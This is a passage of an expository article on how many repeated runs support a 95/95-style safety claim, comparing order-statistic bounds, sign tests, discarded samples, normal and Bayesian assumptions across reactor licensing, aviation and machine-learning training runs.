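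The 50% chance that a repeat will exceed the first maximum applies only before either analysis is run. Once the first maximum is known, the chance can be anything from near zero to near one. Pál and Makai's own first set had a maximum of about 45, and only 234 of the 1,000 repeats exceeded it, close to the 23% expected from the lognormal distribution. The 50% result doesn't depend on asymmetry, because the proof in their 2005 appendix covers every continuous distribution. They later acknowledge this and call the result unsurprising.

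They propose the sign test as a replacement. It applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the runs that stay below the limit instead of those that exceed it. They concede that it is very conservative and recommend it only where the stated confidence must be guaranteed, but a safety claim is such a case. The table of required successes in their 2005 paper uses an approximation that is sometimes too lenient. It accepts 108 safe runs out of 110, although a system that fails 5% of the time has an 8.3% chance of doing at least that well.

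The sign test doesn't solve the problem they raise. For a fixed limit, counting failures gives the same verdict as sorting costs, so a repeat analysis overturns a sign-test verdict as often as one based on the maximum. The sign test only avoids reporting a temperature that will change when the analysis is repeated.

Counting successes has an advantage when regulations limit several outputs at once, because a run can be counted as a success only if every output stays within its limit. In one of Pál and Makai's simulated samples of 100 runs, two correlated outputs each broke their limit once, in different runs. Each output had 99 successes on its own, enough for a 95/95 claim, but only 98 runs kept both outputs within their limits, which supports a proportion of 93.8% at the same confidence.

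### Replies from the order-statistics side

Shockling answers that some analyses will come out high and some low, and that the confidence level already accounts for this. In the 10,000 mock analyses, the 59-run maximum averaged 1921 °F, about 150 °F above the true 0.95-quantile, with a standard deviation of 101 °F. The maximum varied widely between analyses, but it fell below the true quantile only about as often as the confidence level allows. The average was also 279 °F below the legal limit, so most repeats would have reported a different temperature that was still within the limit.

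Shockling accepts that the instability is a drawback of small samples and recommends more runs. A regulator wants more runs because they make the occasional underestimate less severe, and a plant operator wants them because an accidental overestimate can restrict the plant's operation. With 181 runs and a correspondingly lower rank, the standard deviation fell to 46 °F.

A second reply is that the pessimism built into the simulation makes real analyses safer than the theory requires. When Shockling assumed a code that overestimates temperatures by 80 °F, with a random error of 30 °F, the share of 59-run analyses that bounded the true quantile rose from 94.9% to 99.7%. In *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from the Spanish nuclear regulator, Mendizábal Sanz (2024) similarly says that a regulator may see an advantage in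 less efficient methods because their high estimates add safety margin.

Much of the published exchange concerned several outputs instead of repeatability. Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, distinguish "bracketing", where the analyst bounds a required share of each output separately, from "coverage", where one region must enclose that share of all combined outputs. They show that the confidence depends on how strongly the outputs are correlated. Shockling found that 59 runs bounded peak temperature and oxidation of the tubes with about 95% confidence each, but both together with only 92%. A joint 95/95 claim based on the maxima takes 93 runs if the analyst assumes nothing about correlation. Makai commented in the same journal, and Wallis replied (2007).

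Martin and Nutt (2011), in *Perspectives on the application of order-statistics in best-estimate plus uncertainty nuclear safety*, endorse a "Testing Method" that works directly from the regulatory limits, and they discuss acceptance rules that allow a limited number of failed runs. This approach appears close to the sign test, so the two sides may have disagreed more about what was wrong with the maximum than about what to do.

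### What the objection establishes

Pál and Makai's own simulation supports the defenders on the error rate. About 940 of their 1,000 maxima were above the true 0.95-quantile, within the range of 938 to 964 that they calculated for a valid method. The maxima varied sixfold, but even the lowest, 22, covered 88% of the distribution. The highest, 132, covered all but about one run in a million.

The objection therefore doesn't show that 95/95 claims are false more often than stated. It shows that nobody should quote the maximum as a property of the reactor, or treat its distance from the limit as a precise safety margin. It also matters for verdicts when a system is good but not extremely good. If two analysts each make 59 independent runs and accept the system only if no run exceeds the limit, the results are as follows:

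| True failure probability | One analyst accepts | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 11% |
| 1% | 55% | 49% |
| 5% | 5% | 9% |

A system that fails in 1% of runs is well within a 5% requirement, yet the two analysts disagree about it almost half the time. When they disagree, one of them has rejected a good system, which hurts the developer but is not dangerous.

Reporting the maximum becomes dangerous if the developer repeats a failed analysis until it passes. The lower of two 59-run maxima bounds the 0.95-quantile with only 90.5% confidence, and the lowest of ten with 61%. The developer should instead combine all the runs, including those from failed analyses, and calculate the bound for the total number of runs.

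## How the chosen proportion and rank change conservativeness

A 95/95 claim can report the maximum of 59 or more runs, the second-largest value from 93 runs, or the third-largest from 124. All three limit false acceptance to 5%, but they differ greatly in how often they pass good systems. A system that exceeds the bar in only 1% of runs passes about 55% of the time with the maximum of 59, 76% with the second-largest of 93 and 87% with the third-largest of 124.

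### Three settings that are easy to confuse

People may call a test stricter because it covers a larger proportion of runs, has a higher confidence, or reports a value nearer the top of the sorted list. The analyst sets the proportion and confidence directly, but sets the rank only indirectly, by choosing the number of runs. Reactor engineers count ranks from the top and call the maximum "first order", the second-largest value "second order", and so on.

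Suppose the engineer with the robot arm has made 300 squeezes. The value she reports depends on the claim she wants to make:

| Proportion covered | Confidence | Value reported | Average share of squeezes at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | X(292) | 97.0% |
| 95% | 99% | X(294) | 97.7% |
| 99% | 95% | X(300), the maximum | 99.7% |
| 99% | 99% | none | – |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% moves the reported value up two ranks. Raising the proportion from 95% to 99% instead moves it up eight ranks, to the maximum. If she raises both, she has no valid bound, because that claim requires at least 459 runs.

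If she hasn't made the runs yet, she can support a stricter claim by making more of them. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) measured the effect on conservativeness by simulation in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, as part of choosing a method for the safety analysis of the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Their simulated output follows a normal distribution, so its true 0.95-quantile and 0.99-quantile lie 1.645 and 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The table starts from the 59-run maximum and changes one setting at a time. The last column comes from the binomial formula.

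| Setting changed | Runs | Value reported | Average bound, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that a system failing in 1% of runs passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (95/95) | 59 | maximum | 2.31 | 55% |
| Confidence raised to 99% | 90 | maximum | 2.47 | 40% |
| Proportion raised to 99% | 299 | maximum | 2.87 | 5% |
| Second order | 93 | second-largest | 2.12 | 76% |

Raising the confidence makes the bound more conservative by pushing it further above the same quantile. Raising the proportion raises the quantile itself. For this output, the claim becomes stronger and the bound rises, but the bound is slightly less conservative because it lies 0.55 standard deviations above its quantile instead of 0.67. The pass rate falls to 5% because a system that fails in 1% of runs only just meets a 99% requirement. Raising the order brings the bound closer to the quantile without changing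 the claim.

If the analyst keeps reporting the maximum, adding runs makes it less likely to fall below the true quantile. French (2010), in *Response Surface Modeling of a Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident*, fitted a fast approximate formula to 150 runs of a reactor code and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of 59 accidents and 1,000 sets of 124. The true 0.95-quantile of peak temperature was 1821 °F. The maximum fell below it in 37 of the 1,000 sets of 59 (48 expected in theory) and in 4 of the 1,000 sets of 124 (2 expected). The largest shortfall was about 86 °F with 59 runs and 25 °F with 124.

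The maximum of 124 runs has a confidence of 99.8% for the same proportion. A system that fails in 1% of runs would pass that test only 29% of the time, compared with 87% if the analyst used the third-largest value from the same runs. Reporting only that 124 runs were made is therefore ambiguous, because analysts choose that number for different reasons. Korean analysts make 124 runs to use the third-largest temperature, while according to French, the reactor vendor Westinghouse makes 124 because its analysis has to satisfy three criteria at once.

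### What a higher order buys

The 59-run test produces many false rejections, meaning rejections of systems that meet the requirement, because it tolerates no failed runs. A system that fails 1% of the time averages 0.6 failures in 59 runs, so it often has at least one. In 124 runs it averages 1.2 failures, and the 124-run test allows two. A system that fails 5% of the time averages 6.2 failures in 124 runs and rarely has two or fewer. More runs make the two systems easier to tell apart, so the test can tolerate some failures.

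| Runs | Value reported | Average share of runs covered | Passes if 1% of runs fail | Passes if 3% fail | Passes if 7% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | largest | 98.3% | 55% | 17% | 1.4% |
| 93 | second-largest | 97.9% | 76% | 23% | 0.9% |
| 124 | third-largest | 97.6% | 87% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 153 | fourth-largest | 97.4% | 93% | 32% | 0.5% |
| 181 | fifth-largest | 97.3% | 96% | 37% | 0.4% |
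| 1,000 | 39th-largest | 96.1% | over 99.9% | 94% | under 0.1% |

The third column is k/(n + 1), the average share of all possible runs that lie at or below X(k). It falls toward 95% slowly because its excess over 95% shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the excess takes about four times as many runs.

Most of these tests often reject a system that fails in 3% of runs, even though it meets the requirement. Even a test with 181 runs rejects it almost two times in three. A developer who expects to be that close to the limit needs about 1,000 runs, or has to improve the system until it fails far less often than the claim allows.

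Hong and Woo (2012), in *Review of Higher Order Wilks' Method to Identify Code-based Maximum Parameter Value*, examined the first five orders at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety. For each order, they generated one million sets of random numbers and counted how often the reported value exceeded the true 0.95-quantile. It did so in 94.97% to 95.14% of sets, depending on the order, which is within 0.03 percentage points of the formula's values. They conclude that a higher order benefits designers, who can demonstrate a larger margin, but warn regulators that the resulting limit may be less conservative.

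The warning is right that the reported value is usually lower with more runs and a higher rank. If one analyst makes 59 runs and another makes 124 on the same system, the third-largest of the 124 is below the maximum of the 59 about 69% of the time. But this doesn't help bad systems. The last column of the table shows that a system that fails in 7% of runs is half as likely to pass with 124 runs as with 59. The systems that gain are those with a failure probability below 5%, which meet the requirement as written. A regulator who is uneasy about passing them should require a higher p. The 59-run test is stricter on these systems only because the developer's budget limited the number of runs, and that strictness disappears with a larger budget.

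Hong and Woo also complain that the higher orders take many more runs and then make little use of any value except the reported one. Both drawbacks come from making the bound distribution-free. An analyst who assumed a shape for the distribution could fit it using all the values, but the confidence would then depend on that shape being right.

### How much the bound overshoots

The binomial formula gives the share of runs a bound covers, but not how many degrees or newtons it lies above the quantile, which depends on the distribution. Hallee and Metzroth's results for a normal output show how the overshoot shrinks with the order:

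| Runs (95/95) | Order | Average bound | Overestimate of the 0.95-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | first | 2.313 | 40.6% |
| 93 | second | 2.115 | 28.6% |
| 124 | third | 2.034 | 23.6% |
| 153 | fourth | 1.989 | 20.9% |
| 181 | fifth | 1.954 | 18.8% |

The percentages look large partly because they are based on distances from the mean. For an output temperature with a mean of 1,000 degrees and a standard deviation of 100, the true quantile would be 1,164.5 degrees and the average fifth-order bound 1,195.4, an overestimate of 2.7%. The gap in standard deviations is a safer guide, and it falls from 0.67 at first order to 0.31 at fifth.

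The first 34 extra runs remove 0.20 standard deviations of that gap, and the last 28 remove less than 0.04. Hallee and Metzroth therefore recommend stopping at the fourth order, which takes 153 runs. The method this would replace assumes a normal distribution and came within about 3% of the true value, but it took 1,200 runs. The fourth order overestimates by 21% on average but needs only an eighth of the computing. Further out in the tail, for 99/95 claims, the overestimate also falls with more runs, from 23.6% with 299 to 10.7% with 913.

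Real reactor codes don't produce normal distributions. *Uncertainty Quantification of NEPTUN Analysis Using Wilks's Formula*, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, used the code MARS to simulate an experiment in which water refloods a bundle of hot rods. The analysts ran 10,000 calculations, randomly varying the model's parameters and the measured data, which gave them a close approximation to the true 0.95-quantile of peak temperature. They took the highest of every 59 results as a first-order bound and found second- and third-order bounds in a similar way. The bounds scattered over a range the paper calls "quite broad", especially at first order. The directly estimated quantile stabilized after about 2,000 calculations.

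The paper concludes that showing a sufficient safety margin would require the second or third order, or a full simulation. This advice concerns margins, since the first-order bound has the same confidence as the others. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Uncertainty Quantification Method by Comparing Monte-Carlo Method and Wilks' Formula*, reached a similar view from 3,500 simulated pipe breaks. The 95/95 bound worked as intended, but the first-order limit fluctuated as much as the uncertainty it was supposed to measure. They recommend using an order above the second.

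A higher-order bound can still be many degrees above the true quantile. In *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method*, a study of pipe breaks in a Korean reactor design, even the third-order value was nearly 100 K too high. A third-order bound covers 97.6% of runs on average, whatever the distribution, and the temperature can rise sharply between the 95th and 97.6th percentiles if the hottest few percent of accidents are much hotter than the rest.

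### Discarding the worst samples

Control engineers face the same trade-off in the scenario approach, the optimization method behind the robot certificates described earlier. Its basic form requires the solution to satisfy every sampled constraint. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes that this may be too conservative, because the true probability of violating a new constraint tends to be close to zero and far below the permitted level. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011) lets the engineer drop some of the sampled constraints, which improves the solution but makes it more likely to violate a new constraint.

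For a single reported number, discarding the r worst runs means finding the smallest value that all but r of the costs stay at or below. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, points out that the answer is the order statistic X(n−r). A new run can exceed it only by ranking among the r + 1 highest when added to the list. For continuous costs, the probability of that is

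(r + 1)/(n + 1).

If the engineer discards the hardest of her ten squeezes, the bound drops from 41 newtons to 25, and the chance that the next squeeze exceeds it doubles from 1/11 to 2/11.

Calafiore's formula for the confidence of this bound is the binomial rule for rank k = n − r, where r is the number of runs discarded. For 59 runs and p = 0.95, the confidence is 95.2% with no runs discarded, 80.1% with one and 57.1% with two. Discarding runs while keeping the same confidence requires more runs in total, and *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes this trade-off. At 95/95, discarding two runs requires a total of 124.

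Discarded samples still count toward n, so Calafiore's term for them, "admissible exceptions", is more accurate. An engineer who deleted the two worst of 124 runs and reported the maximum of the remaining 122 would claim 99.8% confidence for a bound whose real confidence is 95.0%.

### Why the number of discards comes first

The analyst may look at the results to decide which runs to discard, but not to decide how many. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) fixes the number of discarded samples in advance and allows any method of choosing them. Suppose an engineer plans to discard two of 124 runs, finds that the third-largest cost is still above the bar, and discards that run too. She is now accepting systems with up to three failures, so a system that fails in 5% of runs passes 12.8% of the time instead of 5.0%. If she is prepared to keep discarding runs until the bound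 falls below the bar, every system passes.

She can use the observed count if the threshold was set in advance. If 4 of the 124 runs exceeded it, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows her to claim with 95% confidence that at most 7.2% of all runs do. This works because the threshold is fixed and only the count depends on the results. The 95% confidence is no longer guaranteed when the results determine both the threshold and the number of runs above it.

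Some methods let the data determine both the proportion and the rank, which weakens the guarantee. In *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Parametric Optimization Problems*, Huang, Goulart and Margellos (2025) ask how many steps a numerical solver needs. Their basic method takes the maximum over n sampled problems. A relaxed version balances a smaller step limit against the total overrun of the problems that exceed it, so the number of exceptions is known only after the optimization. This version uses a different bound, which in effect divides the error level among the possible counts. For 100 runs and 95% confidence, the maximum guarantees that at most 3.0% of new problems will exceed it. If the relaxed version happens to leave no exceptions, it reports the same maximum but guarantees only that at most 6.6% will exceed it, because the count was not fixed in advance.

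One can also commit to a fixed share of the runs instead of a fixed number. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple formula for reporting the value about (1 − p)n/2 places from the top, which uses half the permitted failures. For a 95/95 claim, it prescribes 448 runs and the 12th-largest cost. This is cautious, since the binomial rule gives that value a confidence of 99.5%. With the share fixed, the bound approaches the 0.975-quantile, instead of the 0.95-quantile, as the number of runs grows.

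Discarding becomes more expensive when the analyst chooses several numbers at once. A robot arm may drop a glass if it squeezes too softly, so the engineer might want a range of forces, with both a lower and an upper end. With d adjustable numbers, Campi and Garatti's limit on the probability that too many future runs violate the solution is

C(r + d − 1, r) · Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r + d − 1.

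For d = 1, the factor in front is 1, and the formula agrees with the binomial rule. For a range with two discards, the factor is 3, and a 95/95 claim takes 184 runs. With ten adjustable numbers and ten discards, it is 92,378. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) proves that the factor is unnecessary if the analyst removes samples in batches of d and each batch includes the samples that determine the solution at that stage. For the range of forces, this means dropping the softest and hardest squeezes together, which reduces the required runs from 184 to 153.

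### Who should set the proportion

The mathematics does not determine what p should be. In its 1989 guide, the NRC says it chose the 95% used in reactor licensing "primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice", and it cites other reactor quantities that its staff had already accepted at that level. It applies the same 95% to small pipe breaks, although they are more likely than large ones, reasoning that their risk depends mainly on whether equipment works and operators recognize what is happening.

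Precedent is a weak reason to use the 95% figure in another field. The reactor claim covers 95% of accidents in which a pipe has already broken, and pipe breaks are rare. A robot arm that grips 1,000 glasses a day could satisfy a 95% claim and still exceed the bar 50 times a day. If its owner can tolerate one such squeeze a week, p has to be 6,999/7,000, and a claim with 95% confidence requires about 21,000 runs. The proportion should depend on how often the system will operate, how much harm a failure does, and whether anything else will contain the failure.

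Aircraft regulations make the last of these explicit. Two pieces of the same alloy differ slightly in strength, so designers work with a value that nearly all pieces will reach. The US rule for large airplanes, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* (the eCFR is the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations), requires one of two proportions, both with 95% confidence:

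| Structure | Share of material at least as strong as the design value | Engineers' name | Fewest specimens for a distribution-free bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single member carries the load, and its failure would destroy the component's structural integrity | 99% | A-basis | 299 |
| Redundant structure, where other members safely take over the load | 90% | B-basis | 29 |

Low strength is the danger here, so the bound comes from the low end of the sorted strengths. With the minimum number of specimens, the bound is the strength of the weakest specimen. eCFR's *Material strength properties and design values* makes the same distinction for smaller helicopters.

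The two levels differ only in the proportion. The regulator accepts a larger share of weak pieces where the structure can survive one, but requires an equally reliable procedure for measuring that share. A rough calculation shows why 90% may be enough. If either of two members can carry the load alone and their strengths are independent, the probability that both fall below the B-basis value is at most 1%, the same limit as for a single member falling below the A-basis value. This calculation is not in the rule, and members cut from the same bad batch would not be independent.

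The airplane rule also lets the regulator approve other values, and lets a designer use a higher one after testing a specimen of each item before use. This test gives evidence about the part going into the airplane, so the designer relies less on a claim about the whole population of parts. Software has no close equivalent when the variation is new in every run, because testing a program today doesn't reveal which random choices it will make tomorrow.

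In both aviation and reactor licensing, a regulator decides what proportion p to accept. This is sensible because a developer who sets p can make the claim easier to meet by covering a smaller proportion of runs. The regulator can let the developer choose the rank, provided the developer names it and the number of runs before making the first run. Every rank, with its required number of runs, limits false acceptance to the same 5%, and the developer both pays for any extra runs and benefits from fewer false rejections.

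## What a small number of runs can support

Fifty-nine runs are cheap when each is a quick simulation. When each run trains a large model or risks breaking a robot, a developer may be able to afford only five. The formula p = δ^(1/n) still applies, and for small n it gives weak claims:

| Runs, n | Largest proportion the maximum covers at 95% confidence | Upper bound on the failure probability if no run fails | Confidence that the maximum covers 95% of runs |
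|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 64% |
| 30 | 90% | 9.5% | 79% |

After five clean runs, a developer cannot rule out a 45% failure rate at 95% confidence. From about 20 runs upward, 3/n approximates the third column well because ln 0.05 is very close to −3.

A few runs support claims about the middle of the distribution better than claims about its tail. The worst of five runs lies above the median with 96.9% confidence, and the worst of 11 lies above the 0.75-quantile with more than 95% confidence. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2026) concludes that 10 to 25 training runs allow meaningful inference about how a model's performance varies, but that a detailed analysis of the tails may not be possible when training is slow. With 25 runs, the maximum lies above the 0.9-quantile with 93% confidence, but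 above the 0.95-quantile with only 72%.

### Why a cleverer statistic does not help

Five squeezes give an engineer an average, a spread and gaps between neighboring values, as well as a maximum. She needs an assumption about the distribution to get a stronger claim from this extra information than the maximum alone supports.

Suppose one robot arm always squeezes with between 10 and 25 newtons. A second arm behaves the same way, except that a software fault makes it squeeze with 400 newtons in 6% of trials, so its 0.95-quantile is 400 newtons. In five trials, the fault has a 73% chance (0.94⁵) of never appearing, and the second arm's results then look exactly like the first's. Any method that reports an upper bound below 400 newtons on the first arm's 0.95-quantile will do the same for the second arm in these cases. It will therefore be wrong about the second arm at least 73% of the time,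 even if its stated confidence is 95%.

The fault could be any outcome slightly more common than 1 − p, and the 400 newtons could be any force, however large. The probability that none of the n runs shows such an outcome is close to pⁿ. A distribution-free method that always reports a finite bound therefore has an error level of at least pⁿ for some system, and the maximum achieves that level. A method could have a lower error level by usually reporting no bound. For a 95/95 claim from five runs of the first arm, it could report a bound in at most 6.5% of cases.

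Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found the same limit at a much higher proportion. A self-driving car has to predict where other cars will go, and they argue that its predicted range must hold in all but about one in 100 million ten-second periods. They computed ranges from recorded trajectories of drivers on German highways, without assuming a distribution. The smallest share of cases outside the range that they could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. Projecting that trend to one in 100 million, they would need trillions of kilometers of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometers in 2018. The projection extends far beyond their data, but the inverse relationship is expected from n ≈ 3/(1 − p).

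### A few seeds in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a run is usually a training run with a fresh seed. Highly cited papers often report one, three or five seeds for each combination of algorithm and task, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in the field. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) explains that early experiments were small, but researchers now commonly test systems with millions of parameters on dozens of tasks, which leaves little computing power for repeated runs.

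Much of the effort to improve this practice concerned averages. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explained how many seeds a researcher needs to tell whether one algorithm performs better than another. Later, many researchers reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, with a confidence interval computed by bootstrapping (resampling the observed runs many times). *Position* reports that such intervals are not trustworthy with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Even a trustworthy interval would be of little use for a safety claim, because the interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of the runs.

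To measure how much runs differ, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. In a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. These runs fell outside the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. At that failure rate, a researcher who did three runs would see no failures 34% of the time, and one who did five would see none 17% of the time.

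Their proposed statistic, min-max IPR-90, is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance, divided by the difference between the best and worst scores for the task. They leave out the most extreme runs because a single one could distort the result. Averaged over 21 tasks, the statistic was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, and 12% and 18% for two newer algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2. They suggest 5% as a rough standard, the largest value in their experiments with supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples.

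This statistic describes variation well, but it is not enough for a safety claim. It treats unusually good runs the same as unusually bad ones, and it can be very low when every run fails. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore excluded 27 of their 48 tasks from the averages above, because at least one algorithm did badly on each of them even in its near-best runs. A safety claim needs the percentile at the bad end, which they also report. Over the whole of training, TD-MPC2 had a slightly better median than TD-MPC but a slightly worse 5th percentile, so the choice between them depends on which of the two statistics the user cares about.

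The statistic is also an empirical estimate with no margin for chance. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which widens when there are few runs, but Tanaka and Mahmood consider it needlessly complex for describing variation. They acknowledge that their statistic is less accurate with few runs, but still prefer it to the standard deviation when there are only five. The interval from the best to the worst of five runs contains, on average, two thirds of all possible runs, so a statistic calculated within that interval can't be expected to span the middle 90%.

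### Recipe cards: six rules applied to the same runs

Publishers of language models rarely report results from even three seeds. Choi and colleagues examined the model cards (documentation pages) of 300 language models on Hugging Face that had been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. The sample was the 100 most downloaded models and 200 drawn at random from the next 4,900. Four had no documentation. Of the other 296, three gave results from more than one training run, and none stated how often training fails.

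In the random sample, 56% of the cards listed the seed, but a reader can't tell from the seed how other seeds would have done. Two publishers disclosed that they had released the best of several runs. If a recipe fails in one run out of five, the best of three runs fails less than 1% of the time, so the released model can look far more reliable than the recipe that produced it.

The main experiment compared ways of turning repeated runs into a verdict. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to detect made-up answers, each with four amounts of training data. This gave 36 recipes, and they ran each one 59 times. As before, a run failed if its cost exceeded 0.30. A recipe was acceptable if at most 10% of its runs failed, and the error level was also 10%. They then applied six rules to the same results:

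| Rule: accept the recipe if | Accepted from 5 runs | Accepted from 59 runs | Of those, recipes with more than 10% of the 59 runs failed | Acceptances in which more than 10% of held-out runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mean cost meets the bar | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| the median cost meets the bar | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| a bootstrap upper limit on the mean meets the bar | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
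| the mean plus two standard deviations meets the bar | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
| at most 10% of the observed runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

For the last column, they split each recipe's runs at random into 29 for the decision and 30 for checking it, and repeated this 1,000 times. The first three rules performed badly because they estimate the center of the distribution instead of counting failures.

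The fifth rule counts failures but makes no allowance for chance. With five runs, it accepts any recipe that had no failures, so a recipe that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of being accepted. The Clopper–Pearson rule accepts no recipe with fewer than 22 runs, the minimum needed to support this claim.

The figures in the last column are not error levels. A recipe that fails in 8% of runs is acceptable, but more than 10% of its 30 held-out runs would fail by chance in about 22% of splits, so some of the 8.9% may be false alarms. The 0.6% also depends on the recipes in the experiment. With 29 runs, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepts a recipe only if none of them fail, so a recipe with four failures among its 59 runs passes only when all four are in the held-out set, which happens in 6% of splits. For any recipe, the rule guarantees only that the probability of false acceptance is at most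 10%.

Because of this guarantee, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted fewer recipes than the mean rule, 9 compared with 27. Of the 18 recipes it rejected, 15 had failed in more than 10% of their runs. The other three, all based on the model DeBERTa-v3-base, failed in three to five of their 59 runs, and the rule allows two. Their observed failure rates were below 10%, but 59 runs were too few to establish that their true rates were also below 10%. A recipe that really fails in 5% of runs has only a 43% chance of passing with 59 runs, and needs 128 runs for an 80% chance.

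The other drawback is computing time. All 36 recipes together took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, and the slowest took about 2.6 hours for its 59 runs. Choi and colleagues argue that a publisher does these runs only once, and everyone who reruns the recipe benefits. This is persuasive for small models, but a developer who needs weeks and a data center for each run won't do 59 of them.

### How a rule can become laxer with fewer runs

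The fourth rule in the table accepts 16 recipes from five runs but only 11 from 59, although a test should be harder to pass when there is less evidence.

One cause is that the number of standard deviations stays at two however few runs there are. Even if costs were normally distributed, a claim with 90% proportion and 90% confidence would need at least 12 runs for two standard deviations to be enough. With five runs, it would need 2.74 standard deviations.

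The more important cause is that the occasional failed run makes the standard deviation large. In the RoBERTa-large recipe described earlier, 12 of 59 runs failed and most of the others had a cost near 0.03. If 12/59 is the true failure probability, about 32% of five-run sets contain no failed run. The costs in those sets are close together, so the recipe easily passes the rule. Over all 59 runs, the failures raise both the mean and the standard deviation. If the runs are treated as two tight groups, the standard deviation is about 0.17 and the mean plus two standard deviations is about 0.46, well above the bar of 0.30.

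The rule's good result on held-out runs therefore does not apply to smaller sets. It comes from decisions based on 29 runs each, and only about one in 700 sets of that size would miss this recipe's failures.

### Assuming a normal distribution

An analyst who can't make more runs can add an assumption. The most common one is that costs follow a normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation determine every quantile. The analyst reports the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows as n falls because a few runs estimate both poorly. Standard tables give these multiples for a 95/95 claim:

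| Runs | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 |
| 5 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 2.91 |
| 20 | 2.40 |
| 30 | 2.22 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 |

The ten squeezes have a mean of 20 newtons and a standard deviation of 8.3, which gives a 95/95 bound of 44 newtons. Without assuming a normal distribution, the engineer could claim only that 74% of squeezes stay at or below 41 newtons. But the 44-newton bound depends heavily on the one hard squeeze being in the sample. The other nine alone would have given a bound of 30 newtons, and a normal distribution fitted to them would put the chance of a squeeze as hard as 41 newtons at less than one in 100 million.

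The assumption fails worst when some runs collapse. Suppose each run has a one-in-five chance of collapsing to a cost of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while the other runs have a cost of about 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true 0.95-quantile is 0.5. An analyst who trains five models will see no collapse 33% of the time and will then report a 95/95 bound of about 0.07. If one of the five collapses, the bound is about 1.01, which is above the maximum possible cost. The bound is either far too low or useless, and its real confidence is about 67% instead of 95%. Rarer collapses are harder to catch. If one run in ten collapses, 59% of five-run sets and 35% of ten-run sets contain no collapse.

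Testing for normality first doesn't solve this, because if no run in the set collapsed, there is nothing for the test to detect. Tanaka and Mahmood had 100 runs per task, enough to test the assumption properly, and found that only about 32% of their PPO and SAC results were consistent with a normal distribution. Some of the others were skewed, and some had two separate peaks.

More data will not correct a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape either. Cheng and colleagues fitted normal distributions to 10,000 artificial data points. When the true distribution was not normal, the fit could underestimate the number of rare violations by a factor of ten, and adding data made no difference. On real driving data, they found that the normal model might be acceptable if 1% or more of outcomes were allowed to fall outside the range, but was highly inaccurate for rarer violations. An analyst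 with good reason to expect the runs to form a single group might therefore assume normality for a 95% claim, but not for a claim about rare events.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the failure probability before any runs, and updates it with the results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the claim is true given the prior and the data, whereas confidence measures the method's long-run success rate.

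A convenient family of priors starts with a probability of 1 − pᵇ that at least a proportion p of runs stays within the bar. The number b sets how optimistic the prior is. After n runs without a failure, the probability rises to

1 − pⁿ⁺ᵇ.

The prior therefore counts as b additional clean runs. Even with b = 1, which makes every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the analyst needs 58 clean runs instead of 59 to be 95% sure that at least 95% of runs stay within the bar.

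To reach the same conclusion from ten clean runs, the analyst needs b = 49, which means being 92% sure of the claim before the first run. The ten runs raise that probability to 95%, so nearly all the support comes from the prior, and a reader who doesn't share it has little reason to accept the result.

Such a prior can be reasonable if it comes from many runs of a nearly identical system, but small changes can greatly alter the failure rate. In one comparison by Choi and colleagues, Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs under one recipe and 2% under another that trained longer, at a lower learning rate and with other changed settings. In another, BERT-base had no failures in 59 runs, while RoBERTa-base, a model of similar size with the same fine-tuning settings, had 46. A prior taken from BERT-base would have been badly wrong for RoBERTa-base. New training data can change the failure rate just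 as much.

### Measuring the margin

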